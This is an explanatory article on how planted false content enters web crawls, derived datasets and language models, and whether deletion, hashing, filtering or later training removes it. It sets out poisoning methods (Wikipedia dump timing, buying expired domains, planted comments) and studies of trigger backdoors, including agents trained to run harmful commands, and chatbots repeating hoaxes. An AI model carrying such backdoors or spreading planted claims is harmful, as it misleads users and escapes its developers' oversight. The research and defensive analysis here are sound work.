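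With the best choice of $a$, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of the 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia. Their timing assumptions were cautious, but they ignored the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising 6.5% of Wikipedia in a day. The figure is more useful as a rough guide to the odds of poisoning a single article, where the attacker can also try again with the next dump. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and the foundation may have changed its procedure since, so these numbers apply to 2022.

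Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's dumps. Wikipedia could copy each article, wait, apply any corrections that trusted editors make, and only then release the dump. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Alternatively, the software could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole run. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles ($1 - 2.5/24$). Both measures work less well for rarely visited articles, for languages with few volunteers, and for edits subtle enough to look like improvements.

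A delay before publication might be even more useful to Common Crawl. The October crawl ended on the 18th and came out on the 21st, and in August the gap was four days. A manufacturer who discovers the kettle page a week after the crawl is too late. If Common Crawl held each snapshot for a month, it could remove successfully challenged pages without editing a published file. But a blog has no volunteers checking it as Wikipedia does, and planted content that nobody noticed during that month would still enter the archive.

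### Datasets that only list addresses

Some datasets store links to content instead of copies. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and users download the images themselves. Deleting the original image stops later users of the list from downloading it (they get an error message), but doesn't affect earlier downloads.

The drawback is that whoever later controls an address can change what later users receive. The study calls this split-view poisoning, since the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it can see different things at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M.

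To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues chose ten and bought six expired domains from each. They answered every image request with a 404 error and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate experiment on their own computers, they picked ten images for a model to mislabel. For each one, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and then trained a model on the altered dataset. The model mislabelled six of the ten. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

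The same method could bring back a page that its owner had deleted. If the kettle story were on its own domain and the registration lapsed, someone could buy the domain and put the claim back. A dataset that listed the page's address would then deliver the claim to every new user.

A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, protects against this because for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different hash. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hash $H(x)$ of the original file $x$. Each user downloads whatever is now at the address, $x'$, and keeps it only if $H(x') = H(x)$. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets included such hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool.

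One problem is that websites change files for innocent reasons. The researchers had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had presumably been resized or saved in a new format. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

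Hashes also don't show whether the original page was accurate. If the kettle page already contained the planted claim about lead when the maintainer computed its hash, the page passes the check, and a later correction by the blogger makes it fail. Carlini and colleagues add that a general crawl such as Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

Hashes can reveal later changes to an archive. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) announced that the project had recorded hashes covering all 339 billion of Common Crawl's page captures in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. Anyone can now detect an alteration made after 26 September 2026. Common Crawl can still erase the kettle page, but the deletion would be detectable. Until then, the manufacturer faces a false story in the archive, along with strong proof that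 the archived copy is authentic.

### Crawls that outsiders can't search

Common Crawl's critics can download its files and inspect them. AI companies that run their own crawlers, as OpenAI does with GPTBot, store the results privately. Outsiders know the names of the main crawlers and how to block them through robots.txt, but they generally can't find out how long a company keeps pages, whether it stores each crawl as a separate snapshot, or whether it deletes its copy of a page that later returns a 404. A private crawl might well be easier to clean than a public one, since no outside researchers rely on its files staying the same, but the manufacturer would have to trust the company's statement that it had deleted the page.

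The blogging company's server logs record which crawlers fetched the page and when, but they don't identify a crawler that disguises itself as an ordinary browser or show what happened to a copy afterwards. Companies may also sell or share text they have crawled. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news articles to leading AI developers as training data. The accusation concerns only news articles, but if planted pages are sold the same way, the manufacturer could write to every company in the logs and still miss a developer that had bought the page from one of them.

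## Do copies, citations and derived datasets keep the content alive?

Even if Common Crawl rewrote its files to erase the Tarnbrook kettle page from every snapshot, the claim about lead would still exist wherever someone had already copied it. It might be in dataset builders' filtered collections, on other websites, or in a buyer's guide whose author cited the page without checking it.

### Datasets that preserve an old crawl

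Google researchers built C4, a widely used derived dataset, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Their software kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, discarded very short pages and pages with words from a list of obscenities, and removed repeated passages. These rules select text that looks like ordinary prose, so a false but neatly written report about kettles could pass all of them. It would then stay in C4 even if the blogging company deleted it in May 2019.

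Dataset builders also reuse one another's work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, included C4 in the Dolma dataset it released in 2023, alongside text from other crawls. A page could therefore pass from Common Crawl into C4, then Dolma, and then the OLMo models that Ai2 trained on Dolma. Erasing the page from Common Crawl's 2019 files today would not change C4, Dolma or those models.

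FineWeb, from Hugging Face, covers a much longer period. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe combining 96 snapshots into a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed near-duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because models trained on the data performed better that way. If the crawler fetched the kettle page in four months, FineWeb could contain it four times.

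Those four copies would be easy to find because FineWeb records each document's address and crawl date. Hugging Face could delete the rows and upload the corrected files. But its platform normally keeps earlier revisions of a dataset, so Hugging Face would also have to delete those, and copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

### The recall of LAION-5B

The best-documented recall of a web dataset involved illegal images, not planted text. The German nonprofit LAION had compiled LAION-5B from Common Crawl. Like the smaller LAION-400M, it was a list of links and captions, with more than 5.85 billion entries. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B* puts the number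 of links to such images at 1,008, while heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* puts it at 1,673. LAION took the dataset offline and asked users to stop using it and delete their copies.

LAION then worked with Stanford and two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They supplied hashes of known links and images, which LAION compared with its own entries. Matching hashes meant that nobody had to open the images again or circulate a readable list of illegal addresses. On 30 August 2024, about eight months after withdrawing the original dataset, LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, or about one in every 2.6 million (LAION, 2024).

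LAION says only that it removed "known links to suspected" abuse material from the dataset. Its original filters had missed these links, and it could not promise that the new lists were complete. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* quotes an earlier reply to a researcher who asked about illegal data: "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

People who held the old list could use the new one to clean it, according to Best of AI's *The org behind the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion*. In effect, they would keep only the entries that appear in both:

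$$D_{\text{clean}} = D_{\text{old}} \cap D_{\text{new}}$$

Anyone who had downloaded the actual images had more work to do. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset also had the illegal material, unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it. LAION could ask these people to delete the files but had no way to check that they did.

The recall did not change any model either. Stanford recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, which had worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time of the re-release. That version's weights had been public since 2022, and another Hugging Face account now hosts a copy.

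Recalling the kettle page would be harder than recalling the images. Possessing the images was a crime in many countries, which gave everyone involved a strong reason to cooperate, and expert organisations already had lists of what to look for. No comparable body keeps hashes of planted pages, and developers are unlikely to be prosecuted for ignoring a false claim about a kettle.

Even a well-publicised withdrawal may not stop people from using a dataset. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of pictures of people. The creators of two of these datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Researchers kept using both, partly because copies and modified versions were still online. Someone who downloads a modified version under a new name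 may not know that the original was withdrawn.

### Old text in new crawls

A developer who avoids old datasets and uses only the latest crawl can still pick up old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this with Wikipedia articles, which are useful because Wikipedia keeps every past version. They measured how well a model predicted the versions from different months. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. The month with the lowest perplexity gives what they call the effective cutoff:

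$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{m} \; \mathrm{PPL}(m)$$

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" found that a model's effective cutoff, the date of the text versions it predicts best, often differs from the cutoff its developer states. For example, a model whose training data is said to run to early 2023 might best predict the Wikipedia of 2019, probably because the data contained more text from the older versions. The paper found two causes in open training datasets. New Common Crawl snapshots contained substantial amounts of old text, and deduplication software missed versions that differed slightly.

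The same could happen to the kettle page if the blogger corrects it after other sites have copied it. The next crawl may contain one corrected page and six copies of the original. A dataset builder who blocks the blog's address would then exclude the correction and keep the copies.

Software that compares texts instead of addresses would do better. FineWeb's builders used a method called MinHash, which treats each document as a collection of overlapping five-word sequences. If $s$ is the proportion of all the sequences in two documents that both documents share, the probability that their software identifies the pair as duplicates is

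$$P(s) = 1 - \left(1 - s^{8}\right)^{14}$$

An exact copy has $s = 1$, so the software always catches it. The chance of catching a copy falls to about 77% at $s = 0.75$ and 5% at $s = 0.5$. The software might therefore treat a mirror site as a new document if the site adds its own introduction and a long list of related products, and it can miss pages reworded by a program almost every time.

Removing duplicates also normally leaves one copy of each text, so the planted claim stays in the dataset even when the software finds every match. To remove it, the builder would have to identify one copy as planted and delete all the matching copies too.

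Some propagandists make copies on purpose. In 2026, leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, described plans for tens of thousands of clone websites. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) says the agency expected the material to reach language models as well as people. It also cites an estimate that the pro-Russian Pravda network publishes more than three million articles a year. If investigators got 99% of 20,000 clone sites taken down, 200 would remain, and the operators could replace the rest. These figures cover what propagandists plan and publish, and much of it may never get through a dataset's filters.

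A single new site can also produce a lot of text quickly. Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank whose website, created by an advertising firm with Israeli government money, published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. A chatbot can read a page to answer one question without its developer ever training on it, so Navaroli overstates the risk when she argues that once a chatbot takes in such material, the company keeps it forever and it becomes part of the model's training data. Her warning that sources disappear in training is more convincing, because a claim that comes from the model's weights has no link for a reader to check, unlike a search-based answer.

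### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens. Her team described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and then in two preprints, which are research papers posted online before peer review.

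The team filled the papers with warnings. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. One paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The disease's name was also a clue, because doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye complaints.

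| Date | Event | Days since the blog posts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team publishes the blog posts | 0 |
| 13 April 2024 | First recorded chatbot answers that treat the disease as real | 29 |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint | 42 |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint | 52 |
| 30 March 2026 | A journal retracts a paper that cited one of the preprints | 745 |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment | 753 |
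| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server takes both preprints down | 756 |

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes some of the chatbots' answers about bixonimania from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

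Osmanovic Thunström explained the experiment mainly in terms of training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she began with Common Crawl because most models learn from it. She was surprised that the preprints got through as well as the blogs. AI Central's *Bixonimania*, a commentary on the case, likewise says AI companies' training pipelines took in the papers.

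The dates make training an unlikely explanation for the first answers. The first preprint appeared 13 days after those answers, so only the blog posts could have caused them, and the posts had been online for only 29 days. For training to explain the answers, the posts would have had to be crawled and included in a released model within that time, but pretraining alone takes weeks or months. Live search is much more likely, because a search engine can index a new blog post within a day and Copilot was built around Microsoft's Bing search.

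The wording of the questions also matters. Some users named the disease, and a chatbot can make up a plausible answer about a word it has never encountered, as ChatGPT did when Lasso asked about a private repository. Answers that named bixonimania when users described only their symptoms are better evidence that the chatbot had found the planted text, because it is very unlikely to come up with that word by chance. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions and mentioned screens and blue light.

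Later answers are harder to explain because by 2025 the preprints had been online long enough to enter the training data of new models. A chatbot might have learned the word in training, found it through search, or both. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to separate these possibilities, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The hoax also spread through a citation. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, on dark circles around the eyes described bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström says that being named in a peer-reviewed journal made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she had no comparison group, such as a second fake disease without a citation, to show how much difference the citation made.

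The citation put a copy of the claim outside her control. Taking down her preprints would not have removed the sentence in *Cureus*, which presented the disease as real and left out every joke in the original. According to AI Central, the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* contacted it, nearly two years after publication.

### Did taking the papers down help?

Osmanovic Thunström agreed to the removal of the content she had planted, which people who plant content rarely do. QOSHE's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* (2026), a repost of an Upworthy article, reports that she decided to retract the preprints and keep them privately, where curious people could read them but crawlers could not. L'Indipendente's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that the blog posts were also gone by 13 April.

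Other copies survived. The Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages, has a copy of the first preprint from January 2026. It also saved the Medium account's page on 10 April, the day the preprints came down.

After the *Nature* article, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. The article came out three days before the takedown, and other outlets soon repeated the story. A chatbot that searched for bixonimania in mid-April would have found many pages calling it a hoax, whether or not the preprints were still online. The corrections could be due to the news coverage or the takedown, and no published test seems to separate the two effects. QOSHE also mentions screenshots in which Copilot and Gemini still treat the disease as recently described, but gives no dates for them.

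At least one chatbot still named Thomas Germain as champion after he revealed his hot dog hoax, so publicity did not help there as it did with bixonimania. The bixonimania story received much more coverage, and most headlines said plainly that the disease was fake. That may explain the difference, although two cases are too few to be sure.

Coverage can also introduce new errors. In May 2026 a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central points out that the number was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. Someone who wants chatbots to describe the experiment accurately now has to correct the thread too.

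There is also a case for leaving the preprints online. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, calls whether to do so an interesting ethical question and suggests using the episode to teach students about reliable sources. The papers are the best proof that bixonimania was a hoax. A doctor who follows the citation from *Cureus* and reads about Starfleet Academy will see at once that the disease was invented, whereas a withdrawal notice might suggest an ordinary error in a study of a real disease.

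The warnings were much less useful to chatbots, which repeated the claims for about two years even though the statement that the paper was made up was easy to see. One possible reason is that a system that retrieves single passages may give the model a paragraph about symptoms without the one stating that the patients were invented. A good compromise would be to keep the papers readable, with a warning on every page, and block search and training crawlers. This is close to what Osmanovic Thunström did, except that readers now have to know whom to ask for the papers.

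### Retracted papers

Withdrawn papers can reappear even without a deliberate experiment. In June 2023 someone posted a paper about millipedes on Preprints.org, the server that later hosted the bixonimania papers. Henrik Enghoff, a millipede specialist, found that it credited him with works he had never written. The server's staff suspected that a chatbot had produced the paper, removed it and banned its authors, but Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) reports that it later resurfaced. A preprint server can't stop authors it has banned from posting on another server.

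When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the text online, marks it as retracted and publishes a separate notice. Copies elsewhere may lack the mark, and a dataset made before the retraction will lack it. If a later dataset contains both the paper and the notice, the training software treats them as two unconnected documents. The model may learn from the notice that the paper was retracted, but that does not undo what it learned from the paper.

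*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) covers 217 widely publicized papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores. The researchers also asked ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, and the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

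Some of those claims may be true, since a journal can retract a paper over faked data or missing ethical approval even if its conclusion is right. The missing warnings are more worrying. GPT-4o mini is also old, and a current assistant that looks up a paper is more likely to find the retraction notice.

Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-4o, with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The sample is small, but it suggests that users sometimes learn of a retraction and often don't.

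### Debunked claims in Armenia

Fact-checkers can debunk a claim without removing anything. In March 2026, videos on social media appeared to show the rock singers Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. CivilNet, an Armenian news organisation, showed that the videos were altered versions of genuine footage. In September, Hovhannisyan and colleagues at CivilNet reported asking four chatbots whether internationally famous artists had criticised Pashinyan. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

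The 24 answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. The journalists asked each chatbot one neutral question in Armenian, Russian and English, twice in each language. Even if the answers were independent, with so few of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 65%. The real uncertainty is greater, because asking the same chatbot the same question twice adds less information than asking two different chatbots.

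It is also unclear whether the fake videos caused these answers. The question was broad, so a single real critic among the world's famous artists would have made "yes" correct. The examples CivilNet quotes name other people. Claude mentioned Serj Tankian of System of a Down, and Gemini mentioned the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet could find no such criticism from any of them. The chatbots might have picked up a general story about celebrities turning against Pashinyan and made up which celebrities were involved, or they might have guessed. CivilNet did not trace the answers to particular web pages or to training data.

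The chatbots did much better on the same study's six other false narratives about Armenia, giving only one wrong answer to 144 neutral questions. When CivilNet asked them to write in support of a narrative while playing a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, 53.3% of the responses across all seven narratives were direct propaganda. That figure mostly measures how readily the chatbots follow such instructions. A chatbot can write a convincing article for a position it would reject if asked directly, so it could produce this material even if its developer had removed every planted page from its training data.

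## How much planted content reaches a model, and does its effect fade without removal?

Dataset builders discard most of the pages in a crawl, so the page about the Tarnbrook kettle may never reach a model even if nobody asks for its removal. If it does enter the training data, later training might weaken its effect, but this is much less dependable than filtering. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced a planted preference almost to nothing in some experiments, but in others a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) survived every later stage of training.

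### The odds of entering a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments that someone posts on other people's websites. Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page accepts the text}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction captures it}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

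The second and third apply only to pages that passed the previous step, so about 0.13% of all the crawled pages that an attacker targets would end up in the training data with the planted comment.

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Spam protection that runs on a site's server doesn't show in the stored page, so that figure includes some sites that would block the comment. Many also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, about 23% let people comment without one.

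The researchers replaced the comments on stored web pages with planted text averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse, the program that the builders of Dolma 3 and DCLM used to extract text from web pages. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments and dropped the rest along with menus and other clutter.

Most of the losses come at the third step, filtering. The Dolma 3 filters first reject pages for faults such as too little text, too much repetition or a blocked address, then pages that don't seem to be in English, and finally pages that a quality classifier scores too low. These stages passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, so 5.5% got through all three.

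Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. The filters score a whole page, and 37 words rarely change the score much. Having a language model reword the comments over several rounds didn't significantly raise the pass rate either. Whether a planted comment passes therefore seems to depend mainly on the page around it.

The kettle story is its own blog post, so its author doesn't need anyone's permission to publish it, and the first factor is 1. Extraction will probably keep the story because it is the page's main text. If it then passed the filters at the same 5.5% rate, its chance of getting through would be about one in 18, roughly 40 times that for a page where an attacker tries to plant a comment. A neatly written test report might pass the filters at a higher or lower rate.

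Automated advertisements almost never get into crawled data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads. This is because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

These figures come from one set of tools, and other tools would keep different pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extraction programs and filtered each result the same way. Only 39% of the pages that survived in at least one version survived in more than one. The kettle page could easily be missing from DCLM and present in FineWeb, whose builders used a different extractor designed to keep comments as well as main text. Li and colleagues recommend combining the results of several extractors, which gave them up to 71% more text. A developer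 who does this will presumably collect more planted text as well.

AI companies' private crawlers and filters may differ even more. The 0.13% is a rough figure for English comments in one open pipeline, and it could be several times too high or too low for a commercial model.

### Deleting pages before and after the crawl

A rough estimate shows how much the timing of a deletion matters. Suppose an attacker targets 200,000 pages that a crawler is about to visit. At the HalfLife rates, 6,800 of them accept the comment, and about 260 enter the training set (269 if the three factors aren't rounded). Now suppose site owners delete 90% of the comments, either just before the crawler arrives or just after it leaves.

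| | Deleted before the crawl | Deleted after the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that went up | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Comments online when the crawler arrives | 680 | 6,800 |
| Poisoned documents in the training set | about 26 | about 260 |
| Comments still online a week later | 680 | 680 |

Someone who inspects the live web a week later finds 680 comments in both cases and can't tell which training set is ten times worse. In general, if $N$ is the number of pages targeted, $p$ the inclusion rate and $d$ the share of comments that owners delete before the crawl, the number of poisoned documents is

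$$n = N\,p\,(1-d)$$

The formula doesn't include later deletions. They reduce the planted content in the next crawl, so a developer who trained only on the following month's snapshot would get about 26. A dataset that combines many snapshots, as FineWeb does, still includes the first one.

The calculation assumes that deletions are random. Well-run sites probably delete spam soonest, and their pages may also pass quality filters more often. In that case the 680 surviving comments would be mostly on neglected pages that the filters tend to reject, and fewer than 26 would reach the training data.

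Cleaning up the live web is also inefficient. A comment that is online when the crawler arrives has about a 4% chance of entering the training set ($0.719 \times 0.055$), so site owners must delete about 25 comments to keep one out. The dataset builder has only 260 documents to delete, although someone has to find them first.

### What survives machine rewriting

Some dataset builders now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens made this way. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents a rewriting method that helped produce a seven-trillion-token dataset for Arcee AI's production model AFM-4.5B.

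Graf and colleagues tested whether rewriting removes planted text. They inserted four kinds of planted text into pages that had already passed the filters, using between 257 and 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2%, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. In the fourth kind, which paired a trigger with an unsafe answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the content of the answer survived in 70.0%.

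These results make sense because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words. Rewriting will break many backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but about two times in three it will still pass on the claim that Tarnbrook kettles leach lead.

The researchers did not train models on the rewritten documents, so the survival rates don't show how well a model would learn from them. Some evidence suggests it might learn very well. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies inserted into ordinary web text, using exact copies for one model and varied paraphrases for another. When the biographies appeared many times, the larger paraphrase model, with eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), was better than the exact-copy model at supplying personal details from a name alone. Several rewritten versions of the kettle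 page might therefore teach the claim more effectively than several identical copies.

### How many documents it takes

Models train on billions of pages, but a few hundred planted documents are enough to create at least one kind of backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

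The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the backdoor. The 250 planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to weaken a backdoor of this kind.

If the same threshold applied to the 200,000-page example, deleting the comments before the crawl would defeat the attack, but deleting them afterwards would leave just enough planted documents for it to work. Site owners would need to delete about 62% of the comments before the crawl to bring 260 documents down to 100.

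That threshold probably doesn't carry over directly to short comments. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and a 37-word comment has about 50. Much of their text was also gibberish, which rewriting almost always destroys and a quality filter may well catch. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. With short comments, the attacker might need many more.

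Unlike with triggers, how well a model memorizes ordinary facts and passages depends on their share of the dataset as well as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger dataset memorized the texts less well.

A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. A passage about a person or a product resembles a lot of other text, which can weaken its effect. The kettle claim is somewhere in between. Millions of pages discuss kettles, but perhaps only a handful mention Tarnbrook, and a rare brand name may be almost as distinctive as a trigger.

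The order of training also matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, but it memorised more than usual when they inserted the texts during the last quarter. A planted page's effect can therefore fade before training ends if the page came early, though outsiders have no way of knowing when the model was trained on it.

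### What later training does to a planted preference

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions changes the same weights as deliberate unlearning, though developers don't do it to remove planted content. Graf and colleagues tested how much of a planted preference remained after this fine-tuning.

The experiment used three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short texts favouring the first company, trained the models on 40 and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence praising the first company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would favour each company about half the time. The table gives the increase in how often a model favoured the first company, compared with a clean model of the same size,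 when the planted texts made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (percentage points) | Shift after instruction tuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the planted texts shifted every model by about the same amount. After tuning, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted texts written without labels such as "User" and "Assistant" left no measurable preference after tuning (−0.3 points). With only 20 test texts for each pair of companies, a difference of two or three points could be chance.

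These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes planted claims fade. The amounts of planted text were large. The 1.3-billion-parameter model read about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is roughly a million comments. Even the lowest rate tested, 0.001%, is about 10,000 comments, and it shifted the model by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 afterwards. The 260 comments in the deletion example would total about 13,000 tokens, one-fortieth of the amount planted at that rate, and the experiment doesn't show whether so few would affect a preference.

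Zhang, Rando and colleagues found more persistence in an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of up to seven billion parameters with four kinds of planted content, each making up 0.1% of the data, then fine-tuned the models and trained them further on people's preferences between answers. Three effects were still measurable: gibberish after a trigger, a tendency to reveal private instructions after a trigger, and a bias towards one side in comparisons of products or facts. The gibberish effect persisted even when the planted content was 0.001% of the data. The fourth kind of content, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusal of harmful requests, no longer made the models measurably less safe.

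The two teams tested product preferences in much the same way, so they do seem to disagree about how long those preferences last. Their fine-tuning data, planted texts and model sizes differed, and no one has established which of these differences matters. Both teams measured which sentence a model assigned a higher probability, and researchers in this field often call that a belief. *Layer of Truth* (2025), for example, defines a model's belief as its preference between a true continuation of a text and a false one. A shift of a few points in that measure may never change a chatbot's written answer.

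### Larger models

In Graf and colleagues' table, the effect of planted preferences declines with model size. If that trend continued, today's much larger models would be little affected. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a follow-up on backdoors, suggests the opposite. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. All the training after pretraining was clean.

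When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, the finished agents responded to the more effective of two triggers by producing the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of test prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. The other trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. In a single run with that weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%, although 2,500 is ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. A more complicated behaviour may need more examples, or clean training may remove more of it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the training that turns a model into an assistant.

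They do cite work by Hubinger and colleagues from 2024, which also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those researchers added the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. Nobody appears to have published a test in which planted web text goes through the whole training of a model as large as the leading commercial ones. The worrying trend for backdoors and the reassuring trend for preferences both come from models far smaller than those most people use.

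### Why some effects fade and others don't

Later training changes a model most on inputs similar to its training examples. Clean conversations almost never include a backdoor's trigger, so they rarely correct the model's response to it. But they do include product questions and requests for advice, where a planted preference would show up. Safety training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the failed backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was meant to teach.

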